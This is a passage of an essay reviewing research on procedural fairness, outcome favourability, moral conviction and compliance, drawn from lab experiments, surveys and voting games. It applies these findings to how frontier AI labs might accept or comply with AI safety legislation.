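Lind and Kees van den Bos later offered a third explanation, called fairness heuristic theory. People often have to let an authority make decisions for them without knowing whether they can trust it, so they rely on the fairness of its procedures instead. Procedures should therefore matter less when people have better information, and experiments support this. Voice had less effect when participants already knew whether the authority was trustworthy, knew what other people had received, or learned the outcome before the procedure. MacCoun notes that most of these tests took place in laboratories and that the effect of procedure shrank but rarely vanished. If the theory is right, a lab that has dealt with the same regulator for ten years should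 learn less from another well-run hearing than a newcomer would.

Each explanation has some support. Tyler, Lind and Huo (1999) found that the first two may apply at different times. Before a decision, participants preferred the procedure that seemed likely to get them the best result, but afterwards they judged it by how well they had been treated. So a lab may lobby hard for a forum where it expects to win, and later judge that forum by how well it was treated there.

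### Why losers notice procedure most

An invented example shows how procedure and outcome together affect acceptance. Suppose staff at several companies rate their willingness to accept a decision from 0 to 10, and their average ratings are as follows.

| | Unfair procedure | Fair procedure |
|---|---|---|
| **Got what they wanted** | 7 | 8 |
| **Did not get what they wanted** | 2 | 6 |

A fair procedure raises acceptance by one point among the winners and four among the losers. Losers are still less accepting than winners after a fair procedure, but by two points instead of the five after an unfair one. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of winning or losing depends on whether the procedure was fair.

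Brockner and Wiesenfeld found this pattern across 45 samples that included students, litigants, managers and factory workers, mostly in the United States but also in Germany, Hong Kong and the Netherlands. But their table lists only studies that found a significant interaction on at least one important measure, and a footnote names others that found none or found the reverse. The experiment with the 111 innocent students is among the exceptions, since a better hearing generally helped winners and losers alike. Brockner and Wiesenfeld also decided against a meta-analysis, which would have combined the results into an average effect, because the studies measured such different things. Their review therefore shows that the pattern occurs in many settings, but not how large it usually is.

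The rating scales could explain part of the pattern. On one of LaTour's measures, students who won after an unfair procedure gave an average rating of 8.83 out of 9, so a fairer procedure could hardly have raised it. Those who lost after an unfair procedure averaged 1.45, which left plenty of room for an increase. Brockner and Wiesenfeld reply that winners in most studies rated unfair procedures well below the maximum. On another of LaTour's measures, winners averaged only 5.25 after an unfair procedure, and the interaction still appeared.

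A fair procedure can also make losing more damaging to self-esteem. Schroth and Shah gave students good or bad results on a test of managerial potential and told them that the scoring was fair or unfair. Participants thought better of themselves after a good result than after a bad one, and the difference was much larger when they believed the scoring was fair. Someone who fails an unfair test can blame the test, but a lab that loses after a careful hearing may find it harder to tell its investors that the legislature did not understand the issue.

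People's reactions to a decision also depend on whether they trust the decision-maker. *Trust in Decision-Making Authorities Dictates the Form of the Interactive Relationship* (Bianchi, Brockner and colleagues, 2015) reports three studies in which people who trusted the decision-maker expected decent treatment and showed the familiar pattern of reacting especially badly when both the procedure and the outcome were poor. When people distrusted the decision-maker, they reacted especially well if both were good, because they had not expected it. Brockner, Bianchi and colleagues (2010) had reported the same two patterns in an earlier version with five studies of employees' trust in management.

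In the invented example, people who distrust the authority might give ratings of 4 after an unfair procedure and 8 after a fair one when they get what they want, and 2 and 3 when they do not. The fair procedure adds four points among the winners but only one among the losers. A legislature that hopes to win over a suspicious lab with a year of hearings may therefore find that they mostly sway labs that already trusted it, or suspicious labs that like the final bill.

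### Consultation that backfires

Asking for people's views can leave them more dissatisfied than never asking. In experiments that Robert Folger and three colleagues published in 1979, participants received an unfair reward, and some of them had a say beforehand. Having a say usually made people more satisfied. But when participants learned that their peers also thought the reward was unfair, those who had a say were less satisfied than those who didn't. Folger called this the frustration effect. It is a risk for anyone consulting an industry, because companies usually discuss decisions that go against them with each other.

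One reason may be that people who have a voice in a decision come to expect that they will get what they want, as Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014) found. A company that sends its best engineers to testify may expect at least one amendment, and be more disappointed than an uninvited company if it gets none.

Folger later argued that people resent a bad outcome most when they can easily imagine a better one and the procedure does not justify the one they got. Cropanzano and Folger gave 63 students two tasks, only one of which counted, and all of them did badly on that one. The students were most resentful when they believed they would have succeeded had the other task counted, and when the experimenter rather than the students had chosen between the tasks. A sham consultation produces a similar grievance, because a lab that learns the committee had settled the text before the hearing can easily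 imagine that a real hearing would have gone its way.

Insincere consultation can still work very well on people who do not see through it. MacCoun describes a settlement conference at which the lawyers had agreed on terms, but the plaintiff's lawyer feared that his client would refuse because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, took her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. She told her story and then accepted the lawyers' terms. Critics have long worried that employers and governments can use courtesy and hearings in this way as a substitute for better outcomes. A staged hearing is more likely to backfire with a frontier lab that has lobbyists, because the lab is probably harder to fool than the plaintiff was. An independent researcher or a small developer might never find out that the hearing was staged.

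### From individual cases to general rules

Most of these experiments concern decisions about one person, such as a verdict, a test result, a job or a payment. A safety rule applies to a whole industry, so no company can expect the rule-maker to consider only its case. Several workplace studies are closer to the case of a safety rule because they concern policies that applied to all staff and that staff could not change.

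Greenberg studied 732 clerical employees at a financial company that had banned smoking. The more an employee smoked, the more unwelcome the ban was. Thorough information and a considerate manner made more difference to acceptance among heavier smokers, as Brockner and Wiesenfeld's pattern predicts. Greenberg did not find the same pattern in employees' general attitudes to workplace smoking bans. This fits the idea that people can come to accept a rule without changing their minds about it. However, acceptance here meant things like commitment to the company, intentions to stay and thinking the ban fair, not whether employees complied with it.

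Schaubroeck, May and Brown studied 173 employees of a manufacturing plant during a year-long pay freeze. Half of them attended workshops where they learned that senior managers had tried to take employees' concerns into account, that the freeze applied impartially, and how the managers had reached the decision. In the other half, employees who suffered more hardship from the freeze trusted the company less and were less committed to it. In the workshop group, hardship made no difference to trust or commitment. This is close to the most useful comparison for AI rules, because both groups had the same pay freeze. But the managers' decision procedure was also the same for both groups. The workshops changed what employees knew and believed about that procedure, so the study shows the value of explaining a fair procedure, not of adopting one.

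Another doubt is whether professionals who handle disputes for a living react as students do. MacCoun reports that lawyers and their clients cared about similar features of a hearing, and that both gave more weight to how they were treated than to the money at stake. Litigants in very large arbitration cases also judged fairness much as people in small ones did. Professional representatives in tax audits responded to dignified treatment as taxpayers did, but were more sensitive to the result. A lab's lawyers and lobbyists may well resemble these representatives.

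Evidence on government policies comes mostly from surveys. Tyler and colleagues found that Californians who thought the authorities were fair were more willing to accept their decisions during the 1991 water shortage, and found similar links for Supreme Court rulings and affirmative action. Tyler argues that fair procedures make an authority seem legitimate, which leads people to accept its policies. The political scientist James Gibson objected that people may instead think a procedure is fair because they already see the institution as legitimate. In a 1987 national survey, Gibson found a correlation of 0.42 between perceived fairness and legitimacy, and one of 0.15 between legitimacy and acceptance. The correlation between fairness and acceptance was 0.05, which was not statistically significant.

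Tyler and Rasinski replied that Tyler's theory predicted this. If fairness affects acceptance only through legitimacy, the expected link between fairness and acceptance is 0.42 × 0.15, or about 0.06. The arithmetic is right, but it would come out the same if legitimacy made people both see the procedure as fair and accept the policy. It also implies that fairness has only a small effect on acceptance. Jeffery Mondak tried to settle which causes which by telling some people that the Supreme Court followed its procedures scrupulously, but this did not make the Court seem more legitimate. MacCoun finds that test less persuasive than experiments with invented cases, because Mondak could change only what people heard about the Court, not how it behaved. MacCoun concludes that fairness and legitimacy almost certainly influence each other. A lab's existing respect for a legislature may therefore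 affect how fair it finds a hearing, and a lab that thinks only Congress should regulate AI may find fault with even a very good one.

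## When the outcome or moral conviction outweighs the procedure

A lab that loses a fight over a bill may call the hearings unfair because they were unfair or because it lost. Distinguishing these reasons requires experiments that vary how a decision is made, and few researchers have run them. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, reviewed 500 journal articles on procedural fairness and found only 52 that reported such experiments, of which three measured whether people accepted the decision. The researchers then ran a large series of experiments in Sweden and concluded that a democratic government can do little to win acceptance of a policy by improving the process behind it.

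### Experiments with school rules and party money

Eighteen of their 27 main experiments used written scenarios. In most of these, participants first said whether they wanted their municipality to ban religious symbols, such as veils and crucifixes, from its schools. They then read that local politicians, experts at the school agency or citizens in a referendum might decide the question. Finally, they learned who had decided and whether the ban had gone ahead. The researchers randomly assigned the decision-maker and usually the outcome.

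The other nine experiments involved real decisions. The researchers gave 33 high-school classes an average of about $290 each, which the class could donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a celebration. The students usually discussed the options for about twenty minutes. Then they voted, or their elected representatives or an expert decided, depending on the procedure the researchers had assigned. In both kinds of experiment, participants rated on seven-point scales how fair the decision-making had been and how willing they were to accept and comply with the result.

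### Four paths to acceptance

Esaiasson and colleagues separate four influences, which apply to the invented lab as follows:

- **A, from procedural arrangement to perceived fairness:** the committee holds a proper hearing, and the lab therefore thinks the process fairer.
- **B, from perceived fairness to acceptance:** because the lab thinks the process was fair, it is more willing to follow the law.
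- **C, from outcome to perceived fairness:** the lab loses, and therefore thinks worse of the same hearing.
- **D, from outcome to acceptance:** the lab is less willing to follow the law simply because it dislikes it.

An example with invented numbers shows how people can care about fairness while a better procedure does little to change their acceptance of a law. Suppose every variable runs from 0 to 1, and a better procedure raises perceived fairness by 0.25. If half of that gain carries over to acceptance, the procedure raises acceptance by 0.125. A favorable outcome adds the same 0.125 by making the process look fairer, and it also raises acceptance directly by 0.15, for a total of 0.275. If a lab that lost after a poor hearing would accept the law at a level of 0.4, a good hearing would raise that to 0.525, and winning after the same poor hearing would raise it to 0.675.

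B is the largest number in this example, and looking only at B would make procedure seem very powerful. Tyler's surveys on water restrictions and court rulings measured something close to B. But B can be large even if no change to an authority's procedures would make many more people think the authority is fair.

In the real results, the outcome outweighed the procedure by more than it does in the example. In one comparison, 312 adults recruited at Gothenburg's central station reacted to a decision on religious symbols made either by referendum or by experts. The referendum raised acceptance by about 0.10, and getting the preferred decision raised it by about 0.40. Perceived fairness predicted acceptance in all 27 comparisons, but the outcome affected perceived fairness in 25 of them.

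Esaiasson and colleagues describe the outcome's total effect as consistently about twice that of the arrangement, but most of their estimates show a wider gap. Across all 27 comparisons, the average effect is 0.33 for the outcome and 0.04 for the arrangement, or about two points and a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale. These averages are rough because many of the comparisons share participants and the arrangements include some minor ones, such as whether turnout was high when voters elected the representatives. But even in the comparisons most favourable to procedure, the outcome's effect is roughly twice as large.

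In one of the classroom comparisons, an expert decided what to do with the money, and only some classes could discuss the options beforehand. This resembles a hearing before a committee that makes the final decision. Students who had the discussion rated the process one point fairer on the seven-point scale, but they were hardly more willing to accept the decision. With only 118 students, the comparison could have missed an effect on acceptance of perhaps half a point. It also rarely mattered whether experts or elected representatives decided. If the same holds for AI rules, moving a decision from a legislature to a specialist agency would do little to persuade labs that dislike the decision to accept it.

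Blatant interference had more effect. In some classes the experimenters refused to accept the result of a vote and made the students vote again, this time for the option that had lost. A neutral procedure raised acceptance by 0.135 compared with this forced revote, one of the larger effects of procedure in the series.

The outcome mattered less when real money was at stake. In two written scenarios, students imagined choosing between charity and a celebration, and getting their way raised their acceptance by just over 0.5. In the classes that had actual money to give away, the average increase was about 0.2. Written scenarios may exaggerate how much people mind not getting their way. The effect of procedure was no larger with real money than in the written scenarios.

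The researchers repeated the test on 1,001 adults from a randomly recruited national panel, using an issue then prominent in Swedish politics, whether a municipality should be able to ban begging. Participants thought a referendum was fairer than a council decision, but using one did not significantly change how much they accepted the outcome. Getting the decision they preferred raised acceptance by 0.42.

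### What the Swedish experiments leave open

These results conflict with Brockner and Wiesenfeld's pattern, in which procedure matters most to those who lose. Esaiasson and colleagues tested for this interaction and did not find it. This may be partly because people more readily see a procedure as a sign of their own standing when a decision is about them personally than when it sets a policy for everyone, such as a ban on begging. An industry-wide safety rule is closer to the ban, although a rule that in practice covers five companies also somewhat resembles a personal decision.

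The participants were mostly Swedish high-school students, and none stood to lose millions by complying. The researchers could not randomly assign perceived fairness, so B rests on the assumption that a sense of fairness leads to acceptance and not the other way round. They admit that this assumption is probably too simple, and that people may not clearly distinguish fair procedures from fair outcomes. Both problems would make B look stronger than it is, so correcting them would further weaken the case for procedure.

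More importantly, the experiments measured reactions to only a single decision. Esaiasson and colleagues allow that fair procedures may build trust in an authority over many years, even if they do little for any particular policy. A lab that loses three disputes over testing, reporting and security might trust the legislature more if the procedures were careful than if they were rushed, and the experiments could not have detected this. Their conclusion also concerns an authority whose procedures are already decent, so it does not mean that a legislature could abolish hearings without consequence.

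The experiments also kept the outcome separate from the procedure, but in practice hearings change bills. If a lab's engineers persuade a committee to cut the testing period from six weeks to four, the lab may become much more cooperative. The Swedish evidence suggests that most of that change would come from the shorter testing period rather than from the hearing itself.

Esaiasson and colleagues combined a survey experiment with a study of a real case and found that politicians won more acceptance by listening and explaining than by following majority opinion. This worked only if people believed the politicians had paid attention, and those who didn't get the decision they wanted were hard to convince.

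### Public participation in agency rules

American evidence on regulatory agencies looks more encouraging at first. In *Valuing Administrative Democracy*, Feinstein and Walters tested whether people value how US agencies consult the public, using experiments with 5,805 participants. In the first, 4,050 people read that the Federal Aviation Administration was considering raising the retirement age for airline pilots from 65 to 75. Some read that the agency wrote the rule on its own. Others read that it took comments from anyone interested, sought out groups that would not otherwise have commented, or had airlines, unions, safety advocates and passengers try to agree on a proposal. Participants then answered eight questions on matters such as the agency's legitimacy, fairness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7.

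The average score was 4.42 when the agency acted alone. Ordinary public comment, which US law requires for most such rules, raised it only to 4.57, which was not a significant difference at the usual level. Seeking out missing groups raised it to 4.88, and combining public comment with negotiation among the interested parties raised it to 5.05. That last increase is substantial, at about half a standard deviation. The patterns were similar among supporters of both main presidential candidates in 2024. In a second experiment, participants chose between procedures that differed in openness and length. They generally preferred the more open ones even when these took years longer, though there was a limit to the delay they would accept.

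These findings do not contradict the Swedish ones, because the story about pilots ended before the agency announced its decision, so nobody had won or lost yet. The experiment shows that observers think better of an agency that consults widely, which is mainly evidence about path A. It did not measure whether a pilot of 66 who has to retire, or an airline that wanted to keep him, would accept the decision more readily if the agency had consulted widely.

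One of the eight questions asked what participants would think of an airline that disagreed with the final rule and refused to follow it. If careful consultation makes the public less forgiving of such refusals, it could give a frontier lab a reason to comply even when the lab is unimpressed by the consultation. But the lab would be complying to protect its reputation rather than because it accepted the rule.

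Feinstein and Walters also cite research that did include a decision. Hannah Werner and Sofie Marien found that participation made a process seem more legitimate whether or not people liked the result. Lars Brummel and Lisanne de Blok found that, in the Netherlands, new ways of holding decision-makers to account had the same effect among both expected losers and expected winners. But Alexander Ruder and Neal Woods found little evidence that the usual US procedures made food and drug regulations seem more legitimate, although openly skipping those procedures could make the regulations seem less legitimate. Together with the result from the Swedish classes that had to vote twice, this suggests that a rule-maker may lose more by cutting a step people expect than it gains by adding one they don't.

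### Reasons written for the losing side

Even if a hearing changes nothing, the committee can write a respectful reply to the lab's objections. In *Does Procedural Fairness Impact Public Perception of Judicial Opinions?*, Robinson and Evans (2025) tested whether this kind of writing helps, using court rulings on subjects that divide Americans. In one survey, 861 people watched dashcam footage of a police chase that ended when an officer ran the driver off the road and left him paralysed. In another, 1,785 people watched a protest outside an abortion clinic. Each then read a news story with an extract from a ruling. The researchers randomly varied which side won and how the judge explained the decision. In the even-handed version, the judge called the case difficult, restated the loser's argument and described it as a good point, and conceded that the winner had exaggerated. In the one-sided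 version, the judge called the answer obvious.

Agreeing with the ruling on the chase made people rate it 20 percent fairer, while even-handed reasoning added 5 percent. In the clinic case, agreement added 33 percent and even-handed reasoning added 3 percent. Agreement also had a significant effect on people's broader support for courts, but the style of reasoning did not.

About a third of participants' answers about what the judge had written were wrong, so some participants probably never noticed the difference in style. Among those who did, even-handed reasoning had a larger effect on perceived fairness but still no effect on support for courts. A lab's lawyers will read a committee's replies more carefully than a survey participant reads a news story. They will also look for things the experiment left out, such as whether the committee got the technical facts right. The rulings differed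 only in tone and in what they conceded, so the results are weak evidence about whether a well-argued reply might change a lab's mind on the merits.

### When people think the answer is a matter of right and wrong

Robinson and Evans chose subjects on which people's answers tend to reflect their identity. The psychologist Linda Skitka has proposed a more specific explanation for why some losers ignore procedure. She calls a strong attitude a "moral mandate" if it rests on moral conviction, meaning that the person sees it as a matter of right and wrong. Someone can feel strongly about a tax without thinking that everyone who disagrees is morally mistaken. A moral conviction feels more like a fact that holds everywhere, whatever the authorities say. Skitka hypothesizes that people with such a conviction judge a decision by whether it gets the right answer, and then judge the procedure and the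 authority behind it by the same test.

Skitka and Houston (2001), in *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, tested this with invented murder trials. They first asked 61 students about trials in general, and the students strongly agreed that justice requires convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent. Another 136 students then read one of twelve versions of a newspaper report about a burglar accused of killing a young couple. In some versions the defendant had boasted of the murders to friends, in others somebody else had boasted of them, and in the rest the defendant's guilt remained unclear. The versions also differed in whether the detective lied to a magistrate to get a search warrant and whether the jury convicted or acquitted.

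Whether the verdict matched the defendant's guilt explained 41 percent of the variation in how fair students thought the verdict was, while the conduct of the investigation explained 3 percent. Students rated the process less fair because of the detective's lie, but the lie didn't change their view of the verdict when they knew whether the defendant was guilty. They also thought worse of an honest investigation if it led to the wrong verdict, which is path C again. A proper investigation seemed to make students see the verdict as fairer only when guilt was unclear, and that effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

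A detective's lie may be too small an offence to matter next to a wrongful conviction. So Skitka and Houston ran another experiment in which the defendant was either executed after a proper trial or shot dead by a victim's father on the way into court. The 123 students thought a guilty man's death was about equally fair in both cases, and an innocent man's death equally unfair. When they did not know whether he was guilty, they thought the execution was fairer than the shooting.

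The readers in these experiments knew who committed the crime, which no juror knows. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about whether a particular AI model will cause a disaster, so most AI rules are more like the case of the defendant whose guilt was unclear, where procedure mattered. But people can feel as certain as those readers without having their evidence, and presumably the feeling of certainty makes procedure seem irrelevant.

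Surveys of real controversies show a similar pattern. Skitka and Houston describe a study of public reactions to the case of Elián González, a five-year-old Cuban boy whose relatives in Miami fought his father for custody. Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen surveyed a national sample several weeks before federal agents seized the boy, immediately afterwards, and on the day he returned to Cuba. The strength of people's moral convictions best predicted whether they accepted the result and thought the process was fair. Their opinions before the seizure about how fair the authorities were did not significantly improve the prediction.

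Skitka also surveyed Americans before and after the US Supreme Court ruled that Oregon could allow physician-assisted suicide. *Moral spillovers* (Mullen and Nadler, 2008) reports that moral conviction again outweighed procedure in this survey, and that people thought an institution less legitimate when it failed to uphold their convictions. *Morality and justice* (Skitka, Bauman and Mullen, 2008) reviews such research and draws the same conclusion. If this is right, a legislature cannot count on its reputation to get an unpopular rule accepted, since the people most opposed may treat the rule as evidence against the legislature's legitimacy.

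### Pens, coins and broken rules

Mullen and Nadler asked whether a morally offensive decision also makes people behave worse. They measured 137 students' views on abortion and, a week later, had them read about a doctor on trial for an unlawful late-term abortion. In one version the trial was proper. In the other it was plainly biased against the doctor, with a stacked jury and a judge who blocked the defence's closing statement. Too few students with strong convictions against abortion took part, so they compared students with strong convictions in favour of legal abortion with those who had no strong moral conviction about it.

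On a scale from −3 to 3, students with strong convictions rated their willingness to accept the verdict at 2.07 if the jury acquitted the doctor and −0.58 if it convicted. The other students' ratings hardly depended on the verdict. The bias in the trial had no significant effect on acceptance in either group. This weakens the experiment as evidence that conviction overrides procedure, because even students without strong convictions showed no sign of being influenced by the procedure.

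To test behaviour, the researchers gave students pens numbered in invisible ink and asked for them back at the end. Among the 40 students who read about a guilty verdict, 25 percent of those with strong moral convictions kept their pen, against 4 percent of the others. Those percentages represent only three people out of 12 and one out of 28, which is weak evidence for a theory.

In a follow-up online study of about 100 adults, one group recalled a time when someone else did something immoral, another recalled being frustrated, and a third described an ordinary Tuesday. All then flipped a coin in private, knowing that tails would let them earn extra money. Seventy-six percent of the first group reported tails, compared with 63 and 61 percent of the other two. Only the first group's result differed significantly from the 50 percent expected by chance. However, Mullen and Nadler compared each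 group with chance but not with the other groups, and the gaps between groups are small for samples of this size. A researcher who thinks a testing law is immoral might therefore also become careless about unrelated rules, such as those on confidential data, but this is far from established.

### The dispute over whether conviction overrides procedure

In 2008 Jaime Napier and Tom Tyler re-examined Skitka's evidence and questioned whether moral convictions override concern for procedure. Skitka and Mullen defended their analysis and conclusion in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness* (2008). They argued that when people have strong convictions, their judgements of fairness before a decision have little or no effect on whether they accept it. They conceded that these early judgements sometimes predict how fair people later think the procedure was.

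If a survey asks people after a ruling how fair the court was and whether they accept the result, the two answers will tend to agree even if procedure had no influence, because people who dislike a ruling both rate the court as less fair and are less willing to accept the result. A fairness rating taken before the ruling is the better test because the outcome can't affect it, and on that test Skitka and Mullen have the stronger case. But an early rating misses how the authority behaves in the final stage, when a court hears the arguments or a committee answers objections. Someone who changed their opinion of the court during the hearings would therefore count as evidence against the influence of procedure.

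### Dissenters with moral convictions about AI

None of these experiments concerned AI, so applying them to AI rules is an inference. If it holds, two kinds of dissenter will be especially hard to win over with a fair procedure. One thinks a rule permits a catastrophe, like the staff researcher who believes six weeks of testing will let a lethal model through. The other thinks a rule wrongly suppresses open research, like an open-weight developer who regards publishing a model as a matter of scientific freedom. They want opposite changes to the rule, but both may see a careful hearing that ends in a decision they think is wrong much as Skitka's students saw a proper trial that convicted an innocent man.

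Some people argue in moral language without having a moral conviction. A company whose real objection to a testing law is six weeks of lost sales may call the law a threat to human progress because that sounds better, and a shorter delay may settle the objection. People can also have strong views about catastrophic risk without having a moral conviction about a particular rule. Two researchers could agree that advanced AI might kill millions, while one of them regards the length of a test as a technical question on which the committee may well know better. Mullen and Nadler identified people with a moral conviction about abortion by asking whether their attitude to it was closely related to their core moral values. A rule-maker could ask lab staff the same question about a proposed rule, preferably before announcing the decision.

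Convictions also differ within a lab. A well-run hearing might make the law somewhat more acceptable to executives who care mainly about cost, but not to safety researchers who think it is far too weak or engineers who think it is an insult to open science.

For people with strong convictions, changing the rule or their view of the facts will probably achieve more than consulting them again. An exemption for small research models might satisfy an open-weight developer when no hearing would. Evidence that the tests catch the failures the staff researcher fears could make the researcher less certain that the rule is wrong, and Skitka's students did respond to procedure when they were uncertain. A hearing can be a good place to present such evidence, but a researcher who finds it convincing may accept the rule because of the evidence rather than the procedure.

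## Whether perceived fairness changes what people and companies do

In most experiments on fair procedure, participants only said how willing they were to comply, and they gave up nothing by saying so. A lab that praises a legislature's hearings may still give evaluators as little help as it can. Better evidence comes from what people do when they have to give something up to comply.

### Tyler's survey in Chicago

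The best-known attempt to link fairness to obedience is Tom Tyler's book *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). According to Hamilton's *Understanding Legal Compliance* (1991), Tyler interviewed a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone in spring 1984 and reinterviewed 804 a year later. He asked respondents how often they had broken everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering, shoplifting and drunk driving. He measured legitimacy by asking whether they felt obliged to obey the law and whether they supported the police and the courts.

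People who saw the police and courts as more legitimate reported breaking the law less. *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler's own summary of the research, presents both legitimacy and personal morality as influences on compliance. Morality was the stronger influence, but Tyler concentrated on legitimacy because, as Hamilton notes, authorities can change it more easily. Tyler found that legitimacy depended heavily on whether people thought the police and courts followed fair procedures.

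Tyler relied on people's own reports of whether they obeyed the law. Someone who respects the police may be more embarrassed to admit to drunk driving, so part of the link between respect and obedience may reflect what people admit rather than what they do. The second round of interviews helps to separate cause from effect because it shows how people's views changed after they dealt with the police or a court. But only 291 people in that round had had such an encounter with something at stake, and Hamilton warns that several causal models might fit the same answers. Tyler's respondents were also judging how officials applied the law, not how a legislature had made it.

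Many later surveys found the same pattern, but Nagin and Telep, in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, doubt that fair treatment is the cause. They accept that people who feel fairly treated tend to see the police as more legitimate, and that those who do generally comply more. But they find no evidence that people break fewer laws after a police force changes how its officers behave. For example, a calm, careful driver may get a politer officer and also commit fewer offences, without either causing the other.

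Tyler's defenders can rightly answer that experimenters have changed people's reactions by randomly assigning them to fair or unfair treatment, but those reactions were mostly opinions. When Nagin and Telep returned to the question in 2020, they found encouraging signs that training could change officers' attitudes, and that community policing with elements of procedural justice could improve citizens' opinions of the police. They still saw too little evidence of an effect on law-breaking. Even the link between fairness and legitimacy is less certain than it looked. In *Reassessing the Relationship Between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy*, Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith (2020) took account of whether perceived fairness or perceived legitimacy came first. They found it unclear whether fair policing makes young offenders see the police as more legitimate, though they still credited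 it with other good effects on cooperation and compliance.

### A weak fine that people vote for

Economists can observe compliance directly by having people play games for money. *Why People Obey the Law* (Tyran and Feld 2002; Tyler's book has the same title) describes an experiment with 102 Swiss students in groups of three. Each student received 20 points and could put any number of them into a common fund. Every point in the fund paid half a point to each of the three members. The group therefore gained from each point contributed, but the contributor lost half a point.

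The "law" in this game required students to contribute all 20 points, which cost each of them 10 points overall. A fine of 14 points for disobeying was enough to make a selfish player comply, but a fine of 4 was not. A student facing the smaller fine is in a similar position to the invented lab if the lab faces an expected fine of $500,000 for avoiding a delay that costs $20 million. The experimenters imposed the rules on 42 of the students. The other 60 voted on the rules, and the majority in each group decided. Everyone played anonymously and only once, so nobody could comply to protect a reputation.

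The figures below are average contributions, as a percentage of what the law required.

| | Experimenters imposed it | Group voted for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Fine of 4 points** | 38% | 64% |
| **Fine of 14 points** | 93% | 96% |

Students contributed 30 percent with no law at all, so imposing the weak fine made little difference, while voting for it made a large difference. The heavy fine worked well whether it was imposed or chosen by vote, which suggests that the procedure matters most where enforcement is weak. But a vote can also go wrong, since groups that rejected the weak fine contributed only 22 percent. *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non‐deterrent* (Tyran and Feld, 2006), the published version of the research, also concludes that people comply much better with a weakly enforced law if they choose it themselves.

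The students who voted against the weak fine and lost contributed 68 percent, slightly more than the students who had voted for it. They may have complied because they trusted the others to comply, not because they thought the vote bound them. In a group of three, someone who votes against a rule can lose only if both of the others vote for it. Students expected the other two to contribute about 95 percent of the full amount if both had voted for the law, and only about 25 percent if neither had. Those who expected more from others also gave more themselves.

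### Separating the vote from the voters

Comparisons between chosen and imposed rules have another weakness, because groups already willing to follow a rule are more likely to choose it. Farmers in southern India, for example, are less likely to violate irrigation rules they wrote themselves. But villages whose farmers already get on well may be more likely both to write their own rules and to follow them. Likewise, if labs that voted for a testing pledge later tested more than labs subject to a testing statute, this might be because only labs that liked testing had voted for the pledge.

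Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, found a way around this problem. They put 276 Brown University students into groups of four, who played one another in changing pairs. If both players cooperated, each earned 50 points, and if neither did, each earned 40. A player who exploited a cooperative partner earned 60 and left the partner with 10. After ten rounds, the groups voted on whether to fine exploiters 12 points, which would cut their earnings to 48. With the fine, a player does better by cooperating only if they are at least 94 percent sure that their partner will cooperate too.

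Everyone voted, and then a computer decided at random whether to follow each group's vote. If it ignored the vote, it decided at random whether to impose the fine. The researchers therefore knew how each student had voted, even in groups where the vote did not count. They could compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether their group or the computer had chosen it. These are the percentages who cooperated in the first round with the fine:

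| | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| **Voted for the fine** | 82% | 58% |
| **Voted against the fine** | 41% | 42% |
| **Everyone** | 72% | 50% |

The bottom row exaggerates the effect of voting because supporters of the fine cooperated more and made up 76 percent of the groups that chose it, compared with 52 percent of the groups where the computer imposed it. Cooperation was 55 percentage points higher in groups that voted for the fine than in groups that voted it down. Dal Bó and colleagues attributed about 4 of those points to the different mix of voters, 36 to the fine itself and 14 to the group's having chosen it. At first, the group's choice increased cooperation only among students who had voted for the fine, while those who had voted against it behaved the same whether the group chose it or the computer imposed it.

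Opponents of the fine changed their behavior later. From the third to the sixth round after the vote, they were roughly 30 percentage points more likely to cooperate if their group had chosen the fine. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute this partly to opponents repeatedly meeting supporters, who were cooperating more. The difference then faded. If AI rules work similarly, a lab that lost a vote on testing may start to comply seriously only after it sees the labs that won doing so.

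The same data still show an effect when researchers analyse them in another way. Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019), in *The Democracy Effect*, devised a method that does not require knowing how people would have voted under an imposed rule. In groups that chose the fine, 80 percent of its supporters cooperated and 40 percent of its opponents did. But supporters made up only about 53 percent of all the voters, so the researchers gave them that weight:

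0.53 × 80% + 0.47 × 40% ≈ 61%

Cooperation under an imposed fine was 48 percent, which leaves an effect of about 13 points. A simple comparison would have given 22.

They then tried the method on a different task. At the University of York, 216 students added up numbers for 20 minutes, either for a flat £8 or for 25 pence per correct answer. Some groups voted on how to be paid and a computer chose for the others, but each student's pay depended only on their own work. In a simple comparison, students solved almost seven more problems when their group had chosen payment per answer. After the researchers corrected for who had voted for it, the difference was 3.5 problems and no longer statistically significant. They suggest that a vote may change behaviour mainly by changing what people expect others to do. If that is right, a vote among labs could do more for a rule whose disadvantages depend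 on what rivals do than for one on, say, the layout of a safety report.

### Whether outvoted people comply more

Gallier (2017), in *Democracy and Compliance in Public Goods Games*, combined the two designs. Groups of three voted on the weak fine of 4 points, and a computer randomly determined whether the vote was followed. If the vote was not followed, the computer also randomly determined whether the fine was imposed and whether the group learned how the majority had voted. This let Gallier separate the effect of a group's choice from the effect of learning what the others wanted.

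Voting itself did not raise contributions on average, but it affected different people in opposite ways. Participants tended to contribute less when they merely learned that the others had outvoted them. But people who disliked the rule were more willing to comply if it applied because the majority had chosen it. Of the results from these experiments, this one comes closest to isolating respect for a decision one lost. It rests on few dissenters, because only 27 percent of participants voted against the fine. *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?* (Markussen and Tyran, 2023) also summarizes the same research differently, reporting that voting made supporters comply more and outvoted participants comply less. Gallier's own description is probably more reliable, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely heavily on this result.

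Gallier reports on another experiment, in which Matthias Sutter and Hannelore Weck-Hannemann let participants vote on minimum contributions that were higher for some people than for others. Those with the higher minimums contributed less when the group had set the minimums than when the experimenters had. Frontier labs usually have the larger obligations under AI safety rules, so rules passed by a majority of companies with lighter duties might annoy them more than rules set by a regulator.

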